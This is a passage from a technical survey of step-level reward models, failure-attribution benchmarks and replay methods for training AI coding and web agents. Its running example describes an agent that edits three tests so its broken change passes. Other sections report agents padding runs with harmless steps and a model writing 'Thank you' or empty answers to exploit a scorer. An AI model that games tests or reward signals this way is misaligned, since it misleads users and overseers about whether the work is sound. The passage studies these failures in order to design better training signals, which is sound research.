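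In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Annotators marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. When the reward model chose among many GPT-4 solutions to each problem, it picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. On recent science and mathematics exams it reached 72.9%, against 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. They trained only the reward model, not the model that wrote the solutions.

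Correctness is harder to define for an agent's step. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, point out that clicking a wrong link may do little harm because the agent can go back, while leaving a page to log in leads away from the goal but is necessary. They instead estimate the chance of success after each step, which is commonly done by resuming the run several times from just after the step. In the version they tested, the step gets a label of 1 if any of 16 continuations succeeds. This test is lenient, because a step from which the agent succeeds only 10% of the time still gets a label of 1 in 81% of cases. The method also requires many extra runs and an environment that can return to the middle of a run.

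AgentPRM avoids the extra continuations. If $M_t$ is the model's current score for step $t$, the target for that score is

$$\hat Q_t = M_{t-1} + \sum_{k \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma M_t - M_{t-1}$$

This is the weighted sum of surprises that PPO uses, applied to whole steps. The reward $r_t$ is zero until the run ends, and the target for the last step is the actual outcome. Training reduces two errors at once. Reducing the gap between $M_t$ and its target makes the score reflect a step's *promise*. Reducing the gap between the change $M_t - M_{t-1}$ and the corresponding change in the target makes the score reflect *progress*.

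Xi and colleagues used the scores to search among candidate actions for a 3-billion-parameter agent. On WebShop, the agent solved 76.0% of tasks, compared with 54.5% when the scoring model learned only promise and 57.0% when it scored only outcomes. Labels from repeated continuations took 1.9 times as many tokens to produce, and the agent solved 70.5% of tasks with them. On BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks, there was almost no advantage (89.8% against 89.1%). Each test had about 100 tasks of at most 20 turns, so these results are weak evidence about coding sessions of several hundred turns.

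### Correct, useful or approved

A step can be correct, make success more likely, or have a person's approval. Steps 4, 6 and 8 of the date-parsing run show that a step can have one of these properties without another. The changes in the chance of success are invented.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success, if the grader accepts edited tests | Chance of success, if it restores the original tests | Would the user approve? |
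|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Renames the parameter | No, other code uses the old name | −2 points | −30 points | No |
| 6. Edits three tests | Taken alone, yes: they match the new name | +11 points | −55 points | No |
| 8. Reports the changes | Yes | 0 | 0 | Yes, though the user wanted to know sooner |

The renaming is a mistake, but it barely lowers the chance of success under the lenient grader because the agent can edit the tests afterwards. Editing the tests is competently done and raises the chance of success, but the user objects to it. The final report is accurate and welcome, but the tests have already determined the outcome by then, so a model that predicts success gives the report no credit.

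Even a step's correctness depends on the labelling rule. AgentProcessBench would label step 6 incorrect because it builds on the mistake in step 4. The step judge in OpenClaw-RL comes closer to measuring approval, because it reads the user's next reply. A developer can replay the run from a given step to test an estimate of how much that step changed the chance of success, but the replay can't show whether the user minds edited tests.

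### What critiques and step scores can do for each other

For critiques, the most useful model would predict whether the user approves of each step. Once a reader has assigned the user's claims to steps, the claims can serve as training labels, with approval for step 3 and disapproval for steps 4 and 6. Steps that no claim addresses should stay unlabelled, just as Lightman and colleagues left the steps after the first mistake unlabelled.

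A claim that names a better action supplies both a label and a pair of actions to compare. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) uses such pairs to test whether a model prefers the correct tool call over an incorrect one, given the same history. At step 4, the claim "You should have checked who calls the function" gives searching for callers as the correct action and renaming as the incorrect one.

An experiment with AgentProcessBench gives a rough idea of how much data this takes. Fan and colleagues trained a model on 800 of its labelled runs, and the model's agreement with human labels on the other 200 rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. Every step in those runs had a label, so a developer whose critiques cover three steps out of seventy would presumably need many more runs. Choosing the runs well should reduce that number. In a simulation by Lightman and colleagues, labels were about 2.6 times as efficient when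 most of the labelled solutions were wrong ones that an earlier model had rated highly. A developer collecting critiques could similarly ask users about runs that they disliked but the reward model rates highly.

Step scores can in turn break ties when a claim fits several steps. Suppose a user writes "You changed something you shouldn't have", which fits the edits in steps 3, 4 and 6 equally well. Bayes' rule then divides the claim among these steps in proportion to the probability that each was at fault. If an approval model puts these probabilities at 0.05, 0.60 and 0.90, the claim has a 58% chance of referring to step 6 and a 39% chance of referring to step 4. A success model trained with the lenient grader might put them at 0.10, 0.30 and 0.05. Step 4 would then get 67% and step 6 only 11%, because the test edits in step 6 helped the agent pass. A scorer that measures the wrong property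 can therefore assign a complaint to the wrong step.

A process reward model can also apply what it learned from critiques to runs that nobody critiqued. For example, a model that has learned from many users to expect disapproval when an agent edits tests can score the uncritiqued attempts in a GRPO group, as well as attempts at new tasks. If critiques were assigned to the wrong steps in its training data, the model would spread that error to these runs too.

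### A critic trained on real coding sessions

Wang and colleagues trained a *critic* to score segments of real coding sessions, which they split at the user's messages. They mainly measure a segment's success by *code survival*, the share of its added or changed lines that remain in the version the project finally accepts. Only 4% of the 151,837 segments have this label, so they added 24 *rubrics*, which are features of the agent's behaviour, the user's follow-up and the infrastructure. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment with these rubrics, and the 4-billion-parameter critic learned to predict both the rubrics and success.

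The critic was tested on 148 SWE-bench tasks that the agents solved in some of eight runs and failed in others. Picking a run at random succeeded 57.9% of the time, and picking the run the critic ranked highest succeeded 73.8% of the time. A critic trained on code survival without rubrics reached 63.6%. One trained only on benchmark runs reached 45.6%, which is worse than picking at random.

Predicting which code people keep was harder. Given one segment whose code survived and one whose code did not, the best critic ranked the first higher 69% of the time, where chance is 50%. The benchmark-trained critic did so 45% of the time. The result was also sensitive to how the survival data was used. The 69% came from counting only complete survival as success, and two other ways of using the same data with rubrics scored 51% and 54%.

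Several rubrics closely match the complaints about the date-parsing run: too little analysis of the code, work beyond the request, and risky actions without permission. But all eight steps belong to one segment, so the critic could detect the overstep without tracing it to step 4 or 6. Code survival can't locate it within the segment either. If the user keeps the 12 lines of the fix but undoes 2 lines of renaming and 6 lines of test edits, survival is 60%, and the best critic would count the entire segment as a failure.

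The individual lines contain more information than that average. If they were traced back to their steps, as inline review comments can be, they would show approval of step 3 and disapproval of steps 4 and 6 without a written critique. Wang and colleagues go no finer than segments, and even this tracing would give no score to steps that write no code.

### Scores without step labels

Some recent methods need no step labels at all. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare a model after reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, with the reference model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They prove that if the training reached the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the reference, then

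$$A^*(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. A token that training made more likely has a positive advantage, which they call the *progress advantage*. The formula resembles the advantage in self-distillation, except that it compares the model before and after training instead of with and without a hint.

Oh and colleagues used it to choose among eight attempts at each task on four agent benchmarks. Average success rose from 33.1% for a random choice to 38.8% with one small model, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with another. They chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates these figures, although a single fixed way also beat the alternatives. The results also depend on the reference model. In the puzzle game Sokoban, choosing by scores based on the true reference always picked a successful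 attempt, but using an approximate reference beat a random choice by only 4.1 points. Developers often release only the final model and an early base model, so outsiders usually have to approximate the reference.

The progress advantage can only reflect what the earlier training rewarded. If that training didn't penalise editing tests, there is no reason to expect lower scores for steps that do so. However, a developer who had already trained a model on critiques could compare it with its previous version to score the steps of new runs.

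Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, get their scores by asking. Their method, DM-PRM, sends the log of a run to Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities, and asks of each step whether it made progress toward completing the task. If $p_k$ is the answer for step $k$, that step's advantage becomes

$$A_k = A^{\text{RL}}_k + w\,\frac{p_k - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}$$

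where $A^{\text{RL}}_k$ is the usual advantage, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the answers over all attempts at the task, and $w$ sets the strength.

Adding this to GRPO raised success on household tasks in familiar rooms from 66.3% to 90.0%, and on WebShop from 59.1% to 72.2%. Scoring cost under $20 per training run. Jev's input also includes whether the run succeeded, but an action that had no effect got the same score in successful and failed runs, so the answers don't just repeat the outcome. A developer can use a critique by changing the question. For example, "Did this step change a test without permission?" would turn one user's complaint into a score for every step of every run. Fan, Zheng and colleagues asked only about progress, so it is unknown how well this would work for critiques.

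A critic can also give its judgement in words. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts several short summaries of what may follow an action, then writes a critique that refers to them. The same model uses the critique to revise the action, and training moves the policy towards the revised action. At step 4, such a critique might predict that code elsewhere will break, and the revised action would be to search for callers. This is the same advice the user gave, but it comes before the damage is done. However, the critic learns from the task's reward, and the paper proves that under certain assumptions the critic's text corresponds to the expected reward. If edited tests earned full reward, the critique would therefore not mark step 6 as a mistake.

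### How well step scores match human labels

AgentProcessBench also tests general language models as process reward models. Fan and colleagues had 20 models label the steps that human experts had labeled. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human label on 81.6% of steps, and the best open model matched it on 68.5%. Two human annotators agreed on 89.1% of steps. The same Gemini model found the first incorrect step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of runs. These models date from around the start of 2026, so current ones probably do better.

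The models labelled too many steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, whose value often becomes clear only later in the run. A scorer with this bias would miss some of the faults that users complain about.

Agreement also depends on the kind of step. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains agents that search for answers, compared one model's step labels with a stronger model's. The two agreed closely on final answers (Cohen's kappa 0.82), moderately on searches (0.52) and hardly at all on reasoning (0.12). The figure for reasoning is uncertain because only a tenth of the audited steps were reasoning, but it matters for assigning critiques because a complaint about an unchecked assumption often concerns a reasoning step.

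Labels for only the key steps may be a better test for critiques than labels for every step. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) tests scores for desktop agents on CUARewardBench, which marks only key good and bad actions. These are the actions a person would be likely to mention in a critique.

### How an agent exploits step scores

When step scores are used as rewards, the agent learns whatever raises them, including behaviour that the scorer wrongly rates as good. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this problem to adding the scores up. Its experiments are on mathematics, but the same arithmetic applies to agents.

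Suppose a scorer gives −0.8 to the renaming, −1.0 to the test edits and +0.5 to each of the other six steps. The sum is 1.2. A clean run that reads the test and the parser, fixes the bug, runs the tests and reports has five steps and a sum of 2.5. But if the careless agent also opens four harmless files, its sum rises to 3.2, which beats the clean run. Averaging the step scores would keep the clean run ahead, but the careless agent could still raise its own score by adding harmless steps.

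Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. In their method, PURE, every step up to the worst one receives the worst score, and the steps after it receive 0. To do this without rewriting the training code, they rescale each score $r_i$ and then add the results as usual:

$$r_i^* = r_i \cdot \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}$$

With a small $T$, almost all the weight falls on the lowest score. The table shows the total that each step of the original eight-step run receives from its own score and all later ones. These totals use $T = 0.1$, as in PURE, with no discounting, and are calculated before the trainer subtracts a baseline.

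| Step | Score | Total with the sum | Total with PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the failing test | +0.5 | +1.2 | −0.98 |
| 2. Reads the parser | +0.5 | +0.7 | −0.98 |
| 3. Corrects the parsing | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.98 |
| 4. Renames the parameter | −0.8 | −0.3 | −0.98 |
| 5. Runs the tests | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.88 |
| 6. Edits three tests | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.88 |
| 7. Reruns the tests | +0.5 | +1.0 | 0.00 |
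| 8. Reports the changes | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.00 |

When step rewards are summed, two safe steps at the end cancel the penalty for editing the tests, and four more would raise that step's total to +2.0. Under PURE, adding safe steps has no effect. But PURE also penalizes the correct fix for a fault three steps later, and praising the fix would not help, because praise does not change the minimum. PURE is therefore better suited to ruling out bad steps than to reinforcing good ones.

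In the experiments, training with the sum collapsed after 25 updates. The scorer gave higher scores to steps that planned a solution than to steps that carried it out, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Its average accuracy fell from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum raised accuracy to 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from checking final answers, and the model learned faster. But after 270 updates it began to exploit another weakness in the scorer by writing "Thank you" or nothing at all. The scorer rated each step without access to later steps, so it gave these answers high marks even though no solution followed.

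Agents find similar loopholes. As a control for DM-PRM, Fan, Zheng and colleagues rewarded any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier step with the same result. The agent learned to look around and check its inventory, and after 60 updates it solved 11.4% of household tasks in familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for plain GRPO. On WebShop, even Jev's scores led the agent to browse at first, because an untrained agent buys the wrong products, so buying scored low and searching scored high. Comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches, fixed this.

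Two other designs limit padding without taking the minimum. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, include a reward that pays for each condition, such as finding a required object, only the first time the agent meets it. One can also reward the change in the estimated chance of success, as AgentPRM's notion of progress suggests. Over a whole run, these changes add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (M_t - M_{t-1}) = M_T - M_0$$

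so harmless extra steps cannot raise the total unless they raise the final estimate. An approval score has no such guarantee, because a user can approve of any number of steps.

Judging a run by its lowest step score also gives the agent an incentive to take fewer steps, since a shorter run has fewer chances to contain a bad one. In AgentProcessBench, the weakest agent had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Rewarding the outcome as well counteracts this incentive. Cheng and colleagues got their best result, 53.3%, by adding checked final answers for a tenth of the problems, which also prevented the empty answers. For behavior that no test measures, the equivalent would be to keep collecting human critiques of the agent's newest runs, but nobody has yet measured how many critiques that would take.

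## How accurately language models find the responsible step

In *failure attribution*, a model reads the log of a failed run and identifies the *decisive error step*. This is the closest measured task to assigning a critique, because there is no public set of human critiques matched to steps.

Most benchmarks define this as the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write it as

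$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{correcting the action at step } t \text{ and running on from there leads to success}\,\}$$

Suppose the grader in the date-parsing run restores the original tests, so the run fails. The decisive error step is then step 4, because if the agent had searched for callers there, it would probably have left the parameter name alone and passed. Restoring the old name at step 6 would also have made the run pass, but the decisive error step is defined as the earliest step where a correction would do so.

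### The benchmarks

Most work on this task uses Who&When (2025), a set of 184 failed runs by *multi-agent systems*, in which several language models with different roles pass work to one another. A program assembled the agents for 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps each. The other 58 runs came from systems designed by people and average 29 steps. Human annotators marked one responsible agent and one decisive step in each run. In the first published results, the best methods found the decisive step in 25.5% of the runs with program-assembled agents and 8.8% of the runs from human-designed systems.

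Those logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it was shown. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that a developer could not reliably find the fault from such a log in at least 21% of the runs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full input to every step. Experts first labelled the runs independently, and their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

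TraceElephant also defines the responsible step differently, as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, the label goes to the missed check. In the date-parsing run, this would probably move the label from step 4 to step 6 or later, because the failing tests gave the agent a clear chance to restore the old name. If so, a judge that named step 4 would be right under only one of the two definitions.

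People may also agree less on longer runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) introduces 486 failed runs labelled by hand. Agreement on the responsible step, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.91 for customer-service runs averaging 29.3 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 119.7. The two groups differ in subject as well as length, so the drop may have more than one cause.

*Who&When Pro* (2026) avoids the need for human labels. Its pipeline replays a successful run exactly up to some step, then injects an error that makes the run fail, so the decisive step is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, some with images or video. However, an injected error may be easier to spot than one an agent makes by itself, so *LongRCA Bench* (2026) separates natural from synthetic failures when it compares benchmarks.

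Annotators for TRAIL (2025) marked all the errors they found in a run, which makes their annotations closer to a written critique. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports an average of 4.01 marked errors per trace across 143 TRAIL traces, about 81% of which had more than one.

### Exact hits and near misses

*Exact accuracy* is the share of runs in which the judge names the labelled step. Some papers also report accuracy within one or three steps. If $\hat t$ is the judge's answer and $T$ is the set of accepted steps, an answer is correct within $k$ steps when

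$$\min_{t \in T} |\hat t - t| \le k$$

A developer debugging a system can use a near miss because they will read the surrounding steps anyway, but a training program applies the penalty to whatever step it is given. In the date-parsing run, where the label is step 4, an answer within one step could be step 3, the correct parsing fix, or step 5, which ran the tests. An answer within three steps could be any step except the final report.

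Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, report all three measures. Their method, DeFA, has the highest exact accuracy on Who&When among the results covered here that include both groups of runs. It works in four stages:

1. It splits a long log into segments and examines each in detail, alongside summaries of the others.
2. A language model records which later steps used information from which earlier ones.
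3. The model lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected.
4. A final call compares the candidates. It considers whether the agent could have acted correctly at that point and whether doing so would have turned failure into success.

The table compares DeFA with simpler ways of prompting the same model, GLM-5.2. The figures are percentages of all 184 Who&When runs and of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro.

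| Method | Who&When: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 | Pro: exact | Within 1 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt with the whole log | 17.9 | 46.7 | 68.5 | 69.7 | 80.0 | 89.3 |
| One step at a time | 27.2 | 41.3 | 60.9 | 69.0 | 77.3 | 87.7 |
| Repeatedly halving the log | 31.5 | 44.6 | 60.9 | 64.3 | 74.0 | 91.7 |
| DeFA | 52.7 | 57.1 | 71.7 | 80.3 | 89.3 | 95.3 |

On Who&When, the single prompt missed the responsible step by exactly one step in 29% of runs. When answers within three steps count as correct, it does almost as well as DeFA, and with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it does slightly better (72.8% against 69.0%). But DeFA's exact accuracy is almost three times as high. A developer choosing a judge for training is better off comparing exact accuracy alone, because the looser measures don't show most of this difference.

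### Why one benchmark looks nearly solved

The same model and prompt score 17.9% on Who&When and 69.7% on Who&When Pro. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. With direct prompting, Qwen3.8-Max named the exact step in 72.4% of 1,750 multi-agent text runs from Who&When Pro, 32.4% of TraceElephant's runs, and 11–12% of the runs in each Who&When group. The paper describes the single-agent runs in Who&When Pro as nearly saturated.

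Having a single agent does not explain this. In TraceElephant, a judge that could browse the log found the step in 29.6% of the 44 runs by a single coding agent, about the same as for the two multi-agent systems (30.6% and 30.8%). Whether the errors were injected or occurred naturally probably matters more. Everything before an injected error comes from a run that was going well, so the judge can look for the first step that seems out of place. In a multi-agent run, other agents may then repeat the error or build on it, which gives the judge more wrong steps to choose from. Natural failures often contain several mistakes, some of them harmless.

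Short runs also make the responsible step easier to find. In Jin and colleagues' version of the text runs, a random guess was right 26% of the time, as it would be with about four candidate steps per run. Their method, ReCast, trains a small network to rank the steps using the internal states of a 27-billion-parameter model as it reads the log. After training on other runs from Who&When Pro, it found the exact step in 91.4% of its test runs. When they trained it on their own collection of runs instead and tested it on Who&When, it found the step in 45.4% of runs from the program-assembled systems and 33.3% of runs from the hand-designed ones. A network can evidently learn to recognise the injected errors in Who&When Pro very well, but that is little evidence of how well it would do on natural failures.

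These figures are best compared within a single paper. For example, Jin and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna scored 33.3% on Who&When Pro with a single prompt, less than half of what Deng and colleagues report for other models with the same kind of prompt. The two groups tested different models on different samples of runs, and Jin and colleagues counted only the agents' own actions as candidate steps.

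### Rules that read nothing

A judge's accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it to that of a rule that ignores the content, such as always naming the last step. On the 58 hand-designed Who&When runs, Naagarajan and Streif found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 17% of the time and the last-step rule 12%. The difference is three runs, which could easily be chance. On the program-assembled runs, GPT-4o was right 30% of the time, and a rule of always naming the first step was right 16% of the time.

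GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several newer models on part of Who&When. The table lists their results alongside the other exact-accuracy figures.

| Judge | Program-assembled systems | Hand-designed systems | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position | 16% (first step) | 12% (last step) | Naagarajan and Streif |
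| GPT-4o | 30% | 17% | Naagarajan and Streif |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 11% | 12% | Su and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | Zheng and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | Jin and colleagues |

The Claude and GPT-5.6 models clearly beat the fixed rules, but the figures for hand-designed systems are rough. They appear to come from a test set of only 28 runs, in which case Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 would be a single run. Qwen3.8-Max did no better than a fixed rule, although the single-prompt results above suggest that many wrong answers miss the responsible step by only one.

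Finding the responsible agent is much easier than finding the responsible step. Opus 5 identified the right agent in 82% of the hand-designed runs and the right step in 36%. Identifying the agent is little help when a critique covers a single agent's trajectory, because that agent took every step.

A fixed rule can also score very well because of how a benchmark assigns its labels. Naagarajan and Streif built a set of failed customer-service runs, in most of which the agent gave up before finishing the task. Such a run has no single wrong action, so by convention the label goes to the point where the agent gave up. In three of their groups, always naming the last step was right in 67% to 96% of the runs, more often than any method they tested. They replayed 596 such failures, and only 66 had a step after which the agent could no longer reach the goal.

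When a critique says the agent omitted something, labeling it requires a convention for which step to mark. A judge could score well on these critiques by learning the convention, without being able to identify what the agent should have done.

### Where judges go wrong

Models repeat several mistakes across the benchmarks. One is to choose the step where an error becomes visible instead of the step that caused it. Deng and colleagues describe an example from Who&When in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table that placed *Demon Slayer* tenth. At step 16, another agent left that film out and included the eleventh, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in its place. At step 19, the system answered five instead of six. The mistake is at step 16, but a judge looking for a wrong statement could choose step 19, and one looking for the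 source of the data could choose step 12.

DeFA records links that show how information moved between steps, and these seem to help it choose the responsible step. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final comparison and kept the same candidates, exact accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. Choosing the right candidate is still hard with the links. The labelled step was among the candidates in 83.2% of runs, and DeFA picked it in 63% of those.

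Early mistakes can be especially hard to locate. Chen and colleagues divided each run of Magentic-One, a multi-agent system with a central planner, into thirds. The judge found 8% of the decisive steps that occurred in the first third, 19% of those in the second and 52% of those in the last. The researchers suggest that a poor plan or a false assumption may show no effect until much later, while a late mistake often leaves an obvious contradiction nearby. The other two systems in TraceElephant did not show this pattern.

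Judges can also choose a step that is too early. On the runs where the agent gave up, GPT-4o tended to choose an early cause although the labeled step was near the end. Developers therefore can't correct for position with a simple rule such as "look earlier". Errors also typically came early in Zhao and colleagues' command-line runs, whereas *TRAJDEBUG* reports that critical errors often fall in the middle or late part of a run.

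The most serious problem for the coding runs that users are likely to criticise is that accuracy falls as runs get longer. DeFA found the exact step in 45.8% of Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. It still did better than the seven methods Deng and colleagues compared it with. A SWE-bench run of 40 to 70 turns would fall in the longer group, and a session of a thousand steps is far longer than any run in these tests.

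Some errors come from an incomplete log. When Chen and colleagues removed the input to each step, the accuracy of the judge that browses the log dropped from 30% to 19%. It fell to 17% when they also removed the description of the system. Missing information is the easiest problem to fix, because a developer who trains an agent normally has the complete record, including the agent's instructions.

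### What the models encode

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a model that picks the wrong step still contains information about the right one. They ran logs from Who&When through seven small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and recorded the internal state at the end of each step. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that scores each state by a weighted sum of its numbers, to separate labelled error steps from all others. On a new run, the probe picks the step with the highest score.

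The probes were much more accurate than the models' own answers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best prompt found 14% of the responsible steps in the shorter, program-assembled runs, and the probe found 48%. On the longer runs, the figures were 7% and 29%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode much of the information they need but fail to express it in their answers.

To test this further, they changed how the models produce an answer. They identified two groups of *attention heads*, the parts of a model that draw information from earlier text. Heads in the first group tended to focus on the labelled step in training runs, and heads in the second contributed most to the step number the model wrote. During a new run, they took a vote among the first group and added the winning step's signal to the second. This method, which they call *grafting*, raised the same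 Qwen model's accuracy to 30% on the shorter runs, but only to 11% on the longer ones.

The probe results are less conclusive than they look. A probe learns from labelled runs, so it can rely on patterns specific to the benchmark, such as where labels tend to fall or which kind of agent tends to be blamed. Zheng and colleagues don't report a probe trained only on a step's position, which would have shown how much these patterns contribute. Jin and colleagues also found that, in the last layer of a larger model, the labelled step looked very similar to the steps around it. A trained probe can use a small difference that an overall comparison misses, so the two findings are compatible, but they suggest that the information is hard to use without labelled examples.

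It is also unclear whether stronger models have the same gap. On the shorter runs, direct answers from Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 models already score about as well as the probes did on small models. If the method works for critiques, a developer would still have to collect examples of claims that people had assigned to steps before using it.

### From failure logs to critiques

In terms of Bayes' rule, these benchmarks test only the prior, the probability that a step was at fault before anyone reads the critique. The critique adds the likelihood, which depends on how well its words fit the step. Three experiments give some idea of how much extra information can help, although none used a person's comment on the run.

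When Chen and colleagues gave judges the reference answer to the task, exact accuracy rose from 22.7% to 28.1% with a single prompt and from 26.1% to 30.3% for the judge that browses the log. A reference answer resembles a claim such as "the count should be six", which shows that the result is wrong but not where the mistake happened. The gain of four or five points suggests that claims about results would help only a little.

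Naagarajan and Streif told a judge, Mistral-Small-24B, what kind of step to look for. They explained that when an agent simply stops, the decisive step is the point where it gives up. The judge's accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set of airline runs and from 5% to 31% on another. Apparently it could already read the runs but had been looking for a different kind of step. A critique often specifies the kind of step too. For example, a judge given "you shouldn't have touched the tests" can look for edits to tests. However, the result overstates how much a critique would help, because the explanation nearly gave away which steps were labeled.

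In a third experiment, Deng and colleagues gave DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the agent's accuracy was on average 9.0 points higher than with Trace2Skill's own analysis of the failures. This doesn't show that the diagnoses are accurate enough for penalizing individual steps, because a written lesson can be correct even when the diagnosis gets the step number slightly wrong.

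A critique helps a judge find the responsible step when its wording fits that step best, but it can make the judge less accurate when it describes a symptom. Suppose a judge gives the responsible step a probability of 17% before reading the critique, and the critique fits that step ten times as well as any other. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 67%. But in the case where an agent built a website in the wrong folder, a user might write "the commit failed", which describes a symptom. If the judge starts with 17% on the mistake at step 2 and 10% on the failed commit at step 23, and the critique fits step 23 ten times as well as any other step, the probability of step 2 falls to 9% and that of step 23 rises to 53%.

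The benchmarks also leave out several situations common in critiques. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that Who&When Pro begins with a run that has already failed. If the date-parsing run passes because the grader accepts the edited tests, it has no decisive error step, but the user's complaints still apply to particular steps. The benchmarks don't test how well a judge assigns praise, either. Because every run in them has a labelled step, a judge never gets credit for answering that no step is to blame, which is the right answer when the critic is mistaken.

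A claim can also concern several steps. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) handles this better than most by labelling every step that contributed to a failure. If an agent keeps repeating a query that returned nothing, all the repeats are labelled, but not the first attempt, which was reasonable. That rule would suit a complaint such as "you kept searching for the same thing".

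Even when a benchmark asks for one step, readers can reasonably disagree about which step is responsible. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, and that models have looked worse than they are largely because of benchmark limitations. If so, some of the errors counted above are defensible answers. A critique narrows the choice because the critic usually had a particular fault in mind, so a defensible answer can still be a misattribution if it picks a different fault. The same limit applies to the agreement between models that Yeo and colleagues measured for HINT-SD.

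For now, asking a judge for a short list of steps seems safer than asking for a single step. On TraceElephant runs by Captain-Agent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, ReCast ranked the labelled step first in 36% of cases and among its top five in 78%. Part of that increase comes from having more guesses. A random choice was right about 13% of the time, so five random choices could have found the step in up to about 63% of the runs. But a person can check a list of five, and the claim's wording may rule out most of the steps on it.

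## Checking an attribution by re-running the trajectory

When a judge blames a step, it is guessing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently there. *Replay* tests that guess by restoring the run to that step, changing the action and letting the agent continue to a new result.

A critique reduces the compute needed for replay by shortening the list of steps to test. Suppose a developer tests every turn of a 70-turn run by running five continuations after the original action and five after a replacement. This takes about as much compute as 350 full runs, whereas testing two steps near the middle in the same way takes about as much as ten.

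No study in this section started from a written critique. Most used simulated households, shops or search engines and measured whether the agent completed its task.

### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to score models that diagnose failed runs. For a proposed step $t$ and replacement action $a'$, the procedure is:

1. Restore the environment and the agent's history to the moment before step $t$.
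2. Carry out $a'$ instead of the original action $a_t$, and show the agent the result.
3. Let the same agent continue to the end, $K$ times.
4. Restore the same moment again, carry out the original action, and let the agent continue another $K$ times.
5. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If $R_k$ is 1 when continuation $k$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the estimated effect of the change is

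$$\hat\Delta_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(t, a') \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k(t, a_t)$$

Canale and Soulis call the second term a placebo. It accounts for the fact that an agent may succeed on a second try without any correction. When they picked random steps in failed runs and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded.

Suppose the grader in the date-parsing run restores the original tests, and a developer wants to check step 4. With a search for callers in place of the renaming, four of five continuations pass. With the original renaming, one of five passes. The estimated effect is $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, or 60 percentage points, and its standard error is

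$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{5} + \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{5}} \approx 0.25$$

A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, so the true effect could be anything above about 10 points. Detecting smaller effects takes far more continuations. If both success rates are near one half, telling a 10-point effect from zero takes about 200 continuations on each side.

Much of this error comes from random variation after the step being checked. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces it by reusing the random numbers that selected the agent's words in the original run, so that the two runs differ mainly because of the changed decision. For agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents, this reduced the share of credits with the wrong sign from 21.7% to 6.9%. The method requires tools that always return the same result for the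 same request.

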